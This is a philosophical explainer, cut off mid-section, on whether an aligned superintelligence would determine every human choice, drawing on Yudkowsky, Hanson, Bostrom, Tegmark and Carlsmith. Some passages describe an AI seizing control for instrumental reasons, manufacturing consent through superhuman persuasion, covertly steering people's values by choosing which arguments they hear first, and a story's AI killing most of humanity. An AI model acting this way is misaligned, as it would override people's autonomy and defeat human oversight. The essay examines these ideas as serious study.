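# Would a Friendly AI Determine Every Human Choice?

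## What it would mean for an AI to determine human choices

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds both human organisations and the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. If its aims also match human values, it is a Friendly AI, also called an aligned superintelligence. No such system exists, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will build one and whether its builders could get its aims right. Most arguments about Friendly AI therefore start from the assumption that one exists and can foresee and influence almost everything people do. The question is then whether people in that world would still make their own choices.

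Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed the idea of Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, both when it first becomes able to make real-world plans and however far it advances after that. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. A design that left people free only because the AI could not predict them well enough would therefore fail his test, since a more capable version might be able to.

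The Singularity is the supposed point when AI has improved itself so much that it becomes the main force shaping the future. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI would then have to decide "not only the future, but how much of the future should be decided". He allowed that the Friendly thing to do might be never to acquire such power, though he thought the AI should acquire it.

An AI in that position might be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The definition requires the power to overrule others but doesn't specify how much the agency actually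 decides. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions. A Friendly AI also doesn't have to be a singleton. Yudkowsky considered Friendly AIs of roughly human ability that would hold jobs in the existing economy and argue their case in politics like anyone else.

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

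### Four senses of "determine"

Suppose Ruth keeps the accounts of a hospital, and a small boatyard in another town offers her a job. A Friendly AI operates in her world. She thinks about the offer for a few weeks and accepts it. Someone who says that the AI determined her choice might mean at least four different things.

In one sense, an AI determines a choice if something it did is part of the chain of events that led to that choice. Suppose the AI runs the railways, and a timetable change put Ruth in the same carriage as the owner of the boatyard. Without the change she would have stayed at the hospital, but the AI did not consider her career when it made the change. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a similar point about the people who build an AI. Their choices may alter the whole course of human history, but so may a bird chirping outside their window, because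 small things have large effects in a chaotic world. The bird would be a cause of everything that followed without having decided any of it.

Someone might mean instead that the AI foresaw the choice. Suppose the AI predicts in March that Ruth will accept in May, and does nothing with the prediction. Her brother, who has listened to her complain about the hospital for three years, expects the same. Neither of them has made her go. Foresight also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for the unpredictable part of a person's future wishes. A man might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. An AI that can predict only a 30% chance that Ruth will leave has not foreseen her choice.

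Selecting is a stronger relation than either. To select Ruth's choice, the AI has to compare the future in which she leaves with the future in which she stays, and act on the comparison. It compares them using an outcome ranking, an ordering of possible futures from worse to better. If the future with Ruth at the boatyard ranks higher, the AI might prompt the owner to offer her more money, or it might do nothing because it has already foreseen that she will go. Doing nothing is an awkward case because the AI has added nothing to the events that led Ruth to the boatyard, yet if it had ranked the two futures the other way round, it would have stepped in and she would still be at the hospital. In total determination, an AI selects everything that happens in the world in this way, in detail, including each human choice.

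Finally, the AI might set the limits within which Ruth chooses. Suppose it guarantees everyone a home and an income, and prevents employers from keeping workers by force. Ruth can now consider the boatyard without fear of poverty, and the guarantee may well be why she takes the job there. But the AI made the same rules for everyone, and Ruth's employer played no part in its reasons for making them. The rules leave slack, a range of outcomes among which the AI does not choose so that a person can, and both the hospital and the boatyard fall within that range. People already live within limits of this kind. Yudkowsky gave ageing and death as an example of a background rule of the present world, and people plan their careers around ageing without it determining which career they choose.

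An AI can cause a choice it didn't foresee, or foresee one it didn't cause. It can select an outcome by not intervening, and it can limit a person's options without selecting among them. Great foresight makes these relations harder to separate. Suppose the AI is choosing between two sets of rules and knows that Ruth will leave her hospital job under one and stay under the other. Whether it also selects her job by choosing the rules seems to depend on whether her job affected its decision. People who disagree about Friendly AI often disagree about whether a very capable AI could disregard such consequences when deciding.

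### The Sysop

In 2001 Yudkowsky sketched a possible future he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most people live as software in separate communities, each on its own computing hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that such a world would last. If every new AI founded a community under its own rules, one of them would eventually be an aggressor and absorb everyone who lacked a perfect defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If every community did have a perfect defence, the rulers of one could create and torture any number of victims, and nobody outside could stop them.

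A single operating system beneath all the communities would deal with both dangers. Yudkowsky suggested that it could be almost invisible to someone who disliked interference. She could do whatever she wanted with the matter she owned until she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, and would then get an error message. As he put it, "Omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". The Sysop is a singleton that sets limits, and it has enough power to select everything but no evident reason to do so. Yudkowsky admitted that the scenario sounded like a child's fantasy, and he denied that programmers should choose it. A Friendly AI would adopt or reject it based on the results it predicted, so the AI would also decide how much to leave to people.

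### CEV and the destiny of humankind

With CEV, three years later, Yudkowsky tried to return that decision to humanity. He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want if they knew more, thought more, and were more like the person they wish they were. CEV would do this for everyone together, including how people influence one another, and would act where the results agree.

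Agreement here is not a head count. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement before it steered people into some particular future than before it kept them out of one. Where the course of humankind was not yet predictable, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". (He soon came to regard these rules about agreement as details that the first version of the AI might not contain.)

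One of Yudkowsky's stated motives for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny." The word "ultimately" matters because, although a person's present decision counts for something under CEV, the extrapolation may override it if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. Yudkowsky expected the gap between what people decide and what they would want on reflection to close as they grew wiser, until CEV became something like direct voting. Until then, humankind would be in charge through a machine's estimate of its better judgement. Before the launch, the programmers or a person he called the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and refuse to go ahead. They could not adjust the outcome to their taste, which he thought would amount to taking over the world.

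Yudkowsky acknowledged that the builders would still be making a choice: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He guessed that people would want CEV to provide a kind of emergency first aid, not to do humanity's work or decide its future. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes CEV as a goal only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence, and as far too difficult for a first attempt. The entry also says that a Friendly AI should prevent a rogue AI from destroying people, since nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but should leave pizza toppings alone, since people might never agree on the best ones. Ruth's choice between the hospital and the boatyard looks much more like the choice of toppings.

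### The 2008 exchange with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they largely debated whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly. Hanson (2008), in *What Core Argument?*, thought this very unlikely. He estimated that a single AI would have to double its capability about sixty times to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, and that this was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect.

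The two men also disagreed about what building such an AI would mean, if it were possible. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected to the description of his plan as "a God to rule over us all". He imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules and then fade from view. If that was a god, he said, then the fact that people now age and die was a malevolent god. He added that this was only his own picture and that he had no right to program it into an AI.

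Hanson replied that under this indirect plan, an AI that follows the outcome of a process for weighing everyone's wishes is still following a process its builders preferred. Similarly, a man's love is still his own whether he loves a particular woman, whichever woman a panel of judges picks for him, or whichever woman the panel's computer program picks. Hanson added that many people would not be grateful to live under the AI's control and would see the attempt to build it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that by this reasoning George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He also refused to count "I choose not to control you" as a form of control.

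A few days later, in *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine being handed unlimited power and to say how he would avoid taking over the world with it. Yudkowsky wrote that doing nothing is also a choice, and that a person who could cure every disease but does not has in a way left the sick to be sick. He answered "yes and no" to whether a person who did nothing would be responsible for every crime that followed. Murderers would still be responsible for their murders, he wrote, and saying that someone took over the world by doing nothing to it would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words. But he held that a person who leaves a decision to others is responsible for the consequences of leaving it to them. Hanson said that he would make no sudden moves, seek advice and think very carefully. He did not disapprove of planning for such power, but objected mainly that an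 unlikely scenario was drawing attention away from more likely ones.

In 2004 Yudkowsky granted that handing over a decision is itself a decision, and in 2008 he denied that choosing not to control people is a way of controlling them. These remarks are consistent if setting limits on people's choices differs from selecting what they choose within those limits. Someone who lets Ruth decide where to work has decided who will choose, but has not chosen the boatyard for her. Hanson's complaint is mostly about the people who decide on the arrangement, and it would stand even if the AI never considered Ruth's job. Neither of them settled whether the distinction holds when the one who hands over the decision already knows what the other will choose.

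### Three answers

One view is that human choice would not survive a Friendly AI. If the AI can foresee each choice and could change it, then leaving people alone is also the AI's decision, so it would determine everything. Others hold that AI would work alongside human activity, as one of several influences on the future. A third view is that the AI would set the rules of the world and leave the choices to people, much as Yudkowsky pictured it in 2008.

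These answers rest on different assumptions. The claim that the AI settles everything assumes that it can predict what individual people will do and that nobody can effectively oppose it. The idea of AI working alongside people fits best where an AI's power is limited or where there are several AIs, and its defenders have more to explain if there is a singleton. Those who would leave choices to people within fixed rules can allow the AI almost any amount of power, but they have to assume that it could know what Ruth would do under each set of rules and still not choose the rules on that basis.

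## The argument that an aligned superintelligence settles everything

The claim that a Friendly AI would determine every human choice follows from five premises. In these premises, a policy is a plan of what the AI will do in each situation it might meet, including those where it will do nothing.

1. For every policy it might follow, the AI can predict what people will do.
2. What people do depends on which policy it follows.
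3. It ranks all possible outcomes from worse to better.
4. It follows the policy that leads to the best outcome.
5. Doing nothing is also a policy.

If all five hold, the AI compares the futures its policies would lead to, each of which includes everyone's choices, and picks the one it ranks highest. Whatever people then do is part of the future it picked. It cannot avoid this by leaving people alone, because it would do that only if the resulting future ranked highest.

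### The argument as a formula

Let p stand for a policy and h(p) for everything people do if the AI follows p. Together they produce a history of the world, outcome(p, h(p)). V is the AI's outcome ranking in numbers, so a better history has a higher V. If q is the policy the AI follows, then

q = the policy p that maximises V(outcome(p, h(p)))

and what people actually do is h(q).

Suppose the AI is considering three policies towards Ruth while she thinks about leaving the hospital for the boatyard.

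| Policy | What Ruth does | V |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Takes the boatyard job | 70 |
| Prompt the boatyard owner to offer more money | Takes the boatyard job | 69 |
| Prompt the hospital to offer her a promotion | Stays at the hospital | 64 |

The AI does nothing, and Ruth leaves. Now suppose its ranking had given ten more points to the future in which she stays. The promotion would score 74, the AI would prompt the hospital to offer it, and Ruth would stay. Her tastes and her complaints about the hospital are the same in both cases, but her choice changes because the AI's ranking does. In this sense, human choices become a function, h(q), of the AI's choice, q.

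The AI can select only among choices that at least one of its policies would bring about. If Ruth were so set on boats that no promotion could keep her, h(p) would be the same in every row, and the AI would foresee her choice without selecting it. People also influence which policy the AI chooses, because the best policy depends on h, and h depends on what people are like. If Ruth had cared nothing for promotions, the AI would have chosen a different policy. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that Ruth's character fixes only how she would respond to each policy, and that the AI still decides which of those responses happens.

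A commenter on *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, described the same mechanism. The AI can predict how a person's behaviour depends on the inputs they receive, work backwards from a desired behaviour to the inputs that would produce it, and supply them. The commenter pointed out that someone who puts a kettle on a gas stove controls whether the water boils without directing any of the small exchanges of heat inside the kettle.

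The post raised a puzzle about the prediction premise. Suppose the AI shows Ruth a formal proof that she will stay at the hospital. She can read it and leave anyway, so it seems that nobody could have predicted her choice. But telling Ruth something is one of the AI's policies, so h already includes her reaction to it. If she always does the opposite of what the AI announces, the AI can still predict that she will leave if told she will stay, and stay if told she will leave. It can get either result by announcing the other, so being contrary would make her easier to steer. Only an AI that had to announce her choice correctly would fail, and it could avoid the problem by saying nothing.

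### A sip of water

In the April 2022 LessWrong thread *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, someone asked whether people could keep any control in a world with an aligned superintelligence. The thread begins with two pictures of that world. In one, the AI understands people better than they understand themselves and can bring about any outcome it wants, so it settles in advance every choice they face. Creating the AI would be the last real decision humans made. In the other, people stay in charge by limiting the AI's power or shielding human decision-making from it.

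The person who started the thread thought an AI could fit the first picture and still be aligned. They argued that people value the experience of deciding, so an aligned AI would still give them choices they had to think hard about, even if those choices were "fake" in some sense. This fits the formula, because if V gives weight to the experience of deciding, the best policy will include a great deal of it. Ruth would still spend her weeks thinking about the boatyard, and the AI's plan would rely on her doing so.

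One commenter applied the first picture to drinking a glass of water. If taking a sip at 10:04:22 would be 0.000000001% better than at 10:04:25, the AI would arrange the inputs to the person's decision so that they drank at 10:04:22. It might have a neighbour's music stop a few seconds early, for example, and the person would notice nothing odd. The AI would treat everything else in the world the same way.

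The benefit is one part in a hundred billion, which is enough because a maximiser acts on any difference, however small. A policy that scores 70.000000001 beats one that scores 70 just as surely as 74 beats 64. The commenter traced this result to a strict ranking, in which no two outcomes are tied. The commenter thought people in such a world would have lost all control, though not necessarily their agency. The commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could literally settle everything, given the known laws of physics, but could imagine one coming as close as possible and leaving people with far less control than they have now.

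### An AI that runs everything people depend on

In a stronger version of the argument, the AI would not only influence human life but implement it, as a computer implements a program. It might keep people's bodies healthy cell by cell, grow their food, and control the air and light in every building. Some people might live as software on computers it operates. Everything that happened to a person would then happen through something the AI did or kept going, and nothing would be outside its decisions.

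The Sysop that Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have had this relation to people living as software. In his sketch, it ran everything but rarely interfered. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post recalling a talk he gave around 2001, instead describes it as a superintelligence with absolute control.

Implementation does remove one common way of leaving people alone, which is to do nothing. Ruth's brother can do nothing, and the weather, her body and her neighbours will carry on without him. An AI that heats her kitchen has to keep it at some temperature, and no temperature counts as doing nothing. If a warmer kitchen would make her thirsty three seconds sooner, the AI knows whether each setting will bring the sip forward.

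But running something is different from choosing what it does. A computer carries out every step of a chess program's calculations, yet the program determines the move. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* compares a superintelligence to an optimising compiler, a tool that turns a programmer's code into faster machine instructions. The meaning of the original code still determines what the machine does, even after someone has deleted that code. Similarly, the post argues, a superintelligence could simulate a person better than the person's own body does, and the person would still decide what to do.

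A commenter objected that an AI able to control the context of every decision could get whichever decision it wanted. It could, but it might set the context for other reasons. For example, it could set the temperature of Ruth's kitchen by a general rule about health, without considering when she would drink. It would then implement her sip without selecting it. So the claim that the AI settles everything because it implements everything still needs the premises about ranking and maximising.

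In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark stated the demand on the ranking in its most general form. He argued that because people and everything around them are arrangements of elementary particles, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify, quantum effects aside, how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. An AI with such a goal could not be neutral about a glass of water, because the glass and the person holding it are made of those particles. Tegmark meant this as a difficulty for Friendly AI, since time may have no end and a good arrangement reached earlier would usually not last.

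### From the sip to the key decisions

Someone could find it absurd that a superintelligence would determine every sip of water and still expect it to make all the decisions that shape civilisation, such as which technologies to develop and whether countries go to war. It would predict and plan better than any government, and it would not need sleep. It would also have a reason to take control, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings. A participant in the 2022 thread thought a superintelligence would take control for this reason unless its goal was to leave humans in control.

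Mitchell Porter, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks superintelligence would almost certainly end human rule, though he does not think human extinction is certain. He includes governments in which people are nominally in charge, because a superintelligence that was part of the government would do nearly all the thinking behind each decision and therefore most of the ruling. Porter's argument assumes much less than the formula, since the AI does not have to predict individuals or rank every outcome. Its conclusion is also weaker, because an AI could do most of the thinking behind a trade treaty without deciding where Ruth works.

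It might not be bad for an AI to take the key decisions, since humanity doesn't have firm control over its future now. People, companies and states each pursue their own ends with limited knowledge, and the result is often one that none of them wanted, as when fishing fleets empty a sea they all depend on. Most people are cautious about dangerous technologies, yet humanity as a whole keeps developing them. An AI that acted on what humanity would want, as coherent extrapolated volition describes, could coordinate people when they can't do it themselves. But it would have to keep improving its understanding of what people want and never put its own pursuit of control first, and nobody knows how to guarantee either.

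The most obvious benefit would be fewer deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die under present conditions, and found that even a high probability of catastrophe would often be worth accepting. When he posted the paper on a forum, he cautioned that it leaves out other important factors that affect the best timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper a case for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances, since he thinks AI may well kill him before he reaches 65.

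Häggström's objection is about the chance that the AI will not be friendly. If it is friendly, the surgery has succeeded and the comparison supports Bostrom. But the benefits Bostrom has in mind would come from fairly few achievements, such as curing diseases and slowing ageing, and an AI could achieve these without controlling anyone's sips.

The gains from total determination might still add up across many small choices, but each person's share could be tiny. Suppose the sip's benefit is one hundred-billionth of the value of a good day, and the AI improves 10,000 choices a day by this amount for each of eight billion people. Humanity would gain the equivalent of 800 good days every day. Each person would gain the equivalent of less than a hundredth of a second of a good day. If people would give up even one second a day to have their small choices left alone, an AI that shared their values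 would leave those choices to them.

### Why control an AI that shares human values?

One participant in the 2022 thread asked why anyone would need to control a superintelligence aligned with our values. Another asked why anyone would let individual humans control it, since its values would match humanity's better than theirs. A third preferred a Friendly AI to corrupt or biased officials, but said the difference mattered little personally because the commenter wouldn't be the one deciding in either case.

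These remarks are persuasive about the large decisions that most people never take part in. Ruth has no say in interest rates now, and she might lose nothing if an AI set them better. But she does choose her own job. A person can want to control her own life without wanting to control a superintelligence, so the question about controlling the AI gives Ruth no reason to let it arrange her career.

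The question also assumes that the AI's values match human values. Porter discussed a short story by a Polish economist in which they nearly do. An AI that cares about human welfare seizes control of the world, reduces war and crime, speeds up economic growth, and cures cancer and ageing. It then kills 85% of humanity to protect the environment. A few years later it decides to make digital copies of the survivors' brains and destroy their bodies. Porter thought the mass killing unlikely, because such a capable AI could protect the environment through cultural and technological change. He found the digital copying more interesting, because an AI that was right about what is good for people could still make that mistake if it was wrong about what a person is.

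Requiring the AI to ask people first might not prevent such mistakes. Porter pointed out that a superhumanly persuasive AI could get everyone to consent to a wrong plan. In the formula, asking for consent is part of a policy, and the answer is part of h(p). If V rewards consent, the AI will look for a way of asking that gets people to say yes.

Another objection is that people may value control itself. They have long tried to gain more control over their health, their surroundings and their future. If they would still want this after thinking it through, then even a peaceful takeover by a benevolent AI would go against what humanity wants. An AI that shared human values would have to count its own rule as a disadvantage, perhaps a very large one. The claim that people would still want control on reflection is only a guess, though, and they might care less about it once they were safe.

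### What happens if a premise fails

The prediction premise can fail by degrees. If the AI cannot tell what Ruth will do under a policy, it has to work with probabilities and choose the policy with the best average result. Suppose it can raise the chance that she leaves from 30% to 40%. It has then selected the odds without determining her decision, so total determination is false. It might still have almost as much influence over the world as a whole, because an AI can steer a population without predicting each member, much as an insurer can stay profitable without knowing whose house will burn down. How much an AI could predict depends on facts about brains and chaotic systems.

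An aligned superintelligence would also not settle everything if its influence were limited. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that an aligned AI would leave conditions throughout the universe up to "its deliberate decisions" rather than chance or natural selection. The post's author replied that no AI could do this, because keeping effects in line with a goal takes feedback, and an AI could not control its effects that far. If so, the AI would not determine choices beyond its reach, though this limit would not help people living within it.

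Intervening also takes effort. If the effort of bringing a sip forward outweighs a benefit of one part in a hundred billion, the AI won't intervene, and the person will drink whenever they were going to. The AI has still decided not to intervene, but its preference between the two sips has made no difference, because the person would have drunk at the same moment if it had preferred the later one. The effort required therefore protects small choices from being selected by the AI. It does little to protect Ruth's career, where more is at stake, and it protects less as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that already heats the kitchen may need no extra effort to set the temperature that brings the sip forward.

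Ties in the ranking are a more direct problem for the argument. If V gives both sips the same score, more than one policy may be best, and maximising V does not determine which one the AI follows. The AI must still follow one of them, but it causes and foresees the sip without selecting it, because when the person drinks is not its reason for choosing that policy. Exact ties might be rare, though. A sip three seconds later could change when someone leaves the house and whom they meet on the stairs, and any expected difference in value, however small, would break the tie.

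Gaps are harder to get rid of. Perhaps Ruth's life at the boatyard would be neither better nor worse than her life at the hospital, but not exactly as good either. If the two lives were exactly equal, adding a pound a year to the boatyard's offer would make the boatyard better. If it seems wrong that a pound could settle the matter, the two lives are not equal, and no ranking as fine as V exists between them. Single numbers cannot express this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The formula then doesn't determine which job Ruth takes, and the AI could leave the choice to her without passing over anything better. The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion for any choice that falls within such a gap.

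Tegmark gave reasons to expect gaps. There are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) ways to arrange the particles in the universe. Most of the arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and human experience is no guide to how good they are. A goal can also stop making sense as an AI learns more. An AI told to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven might promote churchgoing and compassion until it discovered that there are no souls. Tegmark thought a goal based on "the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way.

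A gap in the AI's ranking would not help Ruth if it only left two lifeless universes unranked, but it might if it came from an undefined idea of a meaningful life, because her two careers could differ mainly in how meaningful they are. Tegmark concluded that the only goals sure to stay well defined are physical quantities such as energy or entropy, and that an AI pursuing one of these could probably do better by eliminating people. If he is right, the AI most likely to have a ranking complete enough to determine every choice is not a Friendly AI.

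However, he may have asked for more detail than a well-defined goal needs. His example of a clear goal was winning at chess, and checkmate is well defined even though it leaves open where most of the pieces end up. A goal for the future could be clear in the same way, ruling out war and disease without specifying sips of water.

The premise that the AI follows the best policy reflects how people in this field have usually thought about superintelligence. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that it would be more accurate to call a Friendly AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process". But an AI might stop at the first policy that was good enough, or have an aim that left some slack. If builders could make such an AI and it stayed that way, it would not settle the choices within that slack, however well it could predict people.

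It is hard to deny that doing nothing is a policy, but the argument depends on whether the AI compares doing nothing with the alternatives by looking at what people would do. The commenter who described the sip of water imagined an AI at the other extreme, a kind of oracle with no preferences about the world beyond a very narrow task. It would do nothing about nearly everything, and it would not select any of the choices people made as a result.

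Finally, V may give weight to how an outcome came about, so that a sip someone took unprompted ranks above the same sip arranged by the AI. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* offers one reason it might, citing the finding that people are happier when they steer their own lives. All five premises could still be true of such an AI. It would predict what people would do, compare the outcomes and follow the best policy, which might well be to leave Ruth to decide for herself. It would have settled her decision only if the choice she was going to make affected the comparison.

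## The claim that human values already fix the path of development

In the argument from policies, the AI's ranking of outcomes determines what people do. But a Friendly AI takes its ranking from human values, so someone could say that people have settled the matter themselves. Their current values, together with the facts, would already determine which course of development is best, and the AI would only have to work out which one that is.

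This claim is strongest if what people value includes their wishes about their own values. For example, Ruth cares a lot about beating her brother at cards but wishes she cared less. She also wants good arguments, but not flattery, to change her mind. W describes all such wishes, for everyone, and F describes all the facts, including how each person would respond to any argument or experience. The claim is that W and F pick out a single best course of development, best(W, F). If so, an AI that knew both would learn nothing by asking people what they want.

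Existing values do settle some apparent choices. Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives two examples in *On the limits of idealized values*. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays each time to swap one holiday for the next. She would drop one of these preferences if she noticed she was paying to go in circles. Both are making mistakes by their own standards, and an AI could correct them without adding any standards of its own. The path claim extends this to everything people will ever have to decide.

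If human values already fix the path of development, total determination by an AI looks less like a takeover. The AI might select every detail of the future, but it would be carrying out instructions people had unknowingly given.

### How CEV invites the claim

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) looks like a procedure for computing best(W, F). The AI would start with knowledge of a person, perhaps a complete readout of their brain, and work out what the person would want. The procedure also covers wishes about wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that he would be horrified by the murder if his hatred faded, so it doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

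CEV would treat humanity's moral growth in a similar way. Yudkowsky suspected that some practice that seems harmless today, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or even sending children to school, will one day appal people as slavery does now. He wanted the AI to find this out early: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If an AI can predict future objections, it may seem that it can also predict the whole course of development.

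Yudkowsky did not claim that human values already fix the path of development. He thought that if a person named Fred spent years learning how to write a Friendly AI, different possible versions of Fred would probably write different ones. When a person is unsure what kind of person to become, millions of later decisions may depend on the answer. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, an early version of the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

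He was also cautious about wishes too far removed from the present for people today to understand. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

In an online discussion of Friendly AI, one person objected that maximising present human values would prevent better ones from evolving. A commenter replied that if people value the evolution of values, then maximising value already takes that evolution into account. This answers the objection that the path claim would freeze human values, because if W includes a wish to keep learning, the best course will include learning.

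But a wish to grow does not specify a direction. Ruth may like the idea that her tastes will change over the next twenty years without having any preference about how they change. Another commenter pointed out that values would probably develop differently under a world government that limited births than without one, and asked how to choose between the results. The reply can defend the path claim only if W also ranks the directions.

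### Whether reflection ends in one place

People often acquire values through accidents of timing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and moves to Delaware with her. He reads Seneca and spends time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to care about quite different things. The path claim assumes that enough information and reflection would cancel such accidents, and Carlsmith doubts that they would.

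He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but for now she regards it as brainwashing. An AI could predict both reactions perfectly and still be unable to determine whether an ideal process of reflection would include the book.

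The AI could ask a person how she wants to reflect, and CEV does include people's wishes about how to extrapolate them. But those wishes may conflict, or depend on what she read last week. Asking an improved version of her doesn't solve the problem, because someone first has to decide what counts as an improvement. Her approval of the process afterward isn't enough either, since brainwashing can also leave people grateful for it. Yudkowsky saw that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different results, each of which the extrapolated people would approve of, though he thought the definitions might also converge. If they don't, the programmers' first definition influences where humanity ends up.

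*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make a future with advanced AI go well, compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in heading will leave them far apart. Similarly, people may agree about values now because their reflection has not gone far enough to separate them. For example, better health appeals both to people who think a good life consists of pleasure and to people who think it consists of getting what one wants. With far more advanced technology, the first group might aim for a state of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second group could see as a loss.

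Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters" and finds more of them in the process of reflection, such as how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical errors and run billions of simulated reflections for each person, but if the results diverged, someone would still have to choose among them.

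None of this proves that reflection would lead to many different values. Nobody has tested it, and there may be wide agreement about what to avoid. Carlsmith, for example, thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If there is an objective moral truth, reflection might also lead everyone towards it. Forethought's essay argues that this truth would probably seem alien to most people, and that they might not act on it even if they believed it. The truth would then determine the best path, whether or not it matched people's present values.

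Betting on convergence anyway is sensible only for people who have no firm values yet. They gain by following reflection if it converges, and they lose nothing if it doesn't, because one result is then as good as another to them. But suppose Ruth is certain that she wants to be loyal to her friends, and following one arbitrary sequence of arguments would make her stop wanting this. She would then lose something she cares about now.

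### The Pólya urn

Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory, shows how a fixed start and a fixed rule can leave the outcome undetermined. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because after the first red draw two of the three balls are red. The chance of drawing blue twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, zero, one and two reds are equally likely.

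The same is true after any number of draws. Write k! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. Any particular sequence of n draws that contains k reds has probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 1,000 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so the share of red eventually settles down. It can settle anywhere from 0 to 1, with equal probability.

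Now suppose the balls are experiences, and each one makes similar experiences more likely. Ruth reads a book about the sea, makes friends who sail, and hears more about boats from them. If people develop this way, human values do not fix the path, because someone could know exactly what Ruth valued at the start and exactly how experiences change her, and still not know what she would end up valuing.

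A defender of the claim could answer that the facts in F include every future draw. If the world is deterministic, an AI that knew everything would know which ball comes next. But the AI's own actions affect the draws, since it may influence which book Ruth picks up, so it can't look up the draws first and then decide what to do. It can learn from F only what would follow from each of its policies. Yudkowsky ran into a similar difficulty with CEV, which was meant to look ahead at a future that CEV itself would shape. He was still working out how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion.

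The urn also shows how much power there is in controlling the draws. Suppose an AI makes the first ten draws red, so that the urn holds eleven red balls and one blue, and then leaves the rest to chance. The probability that red ends up in the majority is now 2,047 in 2,048, compared with one half without the interference. Nobody could prove from the draws that the AI had interfered, because ten reds in a row happen by chance one time in eleven. Similarly, an AI could choose which ten honest arguments people heard first and not interfere after that.

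The result depends on the rule, however. If each drawn ball were returned with one of the other colour, the share of red would approach one half whatever the early draws had been. Reflection may sometimes work like that, as when people tire of an ideal they have taken too far and notice what they have neglected. Where reflection leads therefore depends largely on whether it reinforces its early steps or corrects them, which may differ from one moral question to another.

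### Options on a par and values made by choosing

Even fully settled values might not rank every pair of options, and Ruth the accountant's two careers may be a pair they don't rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

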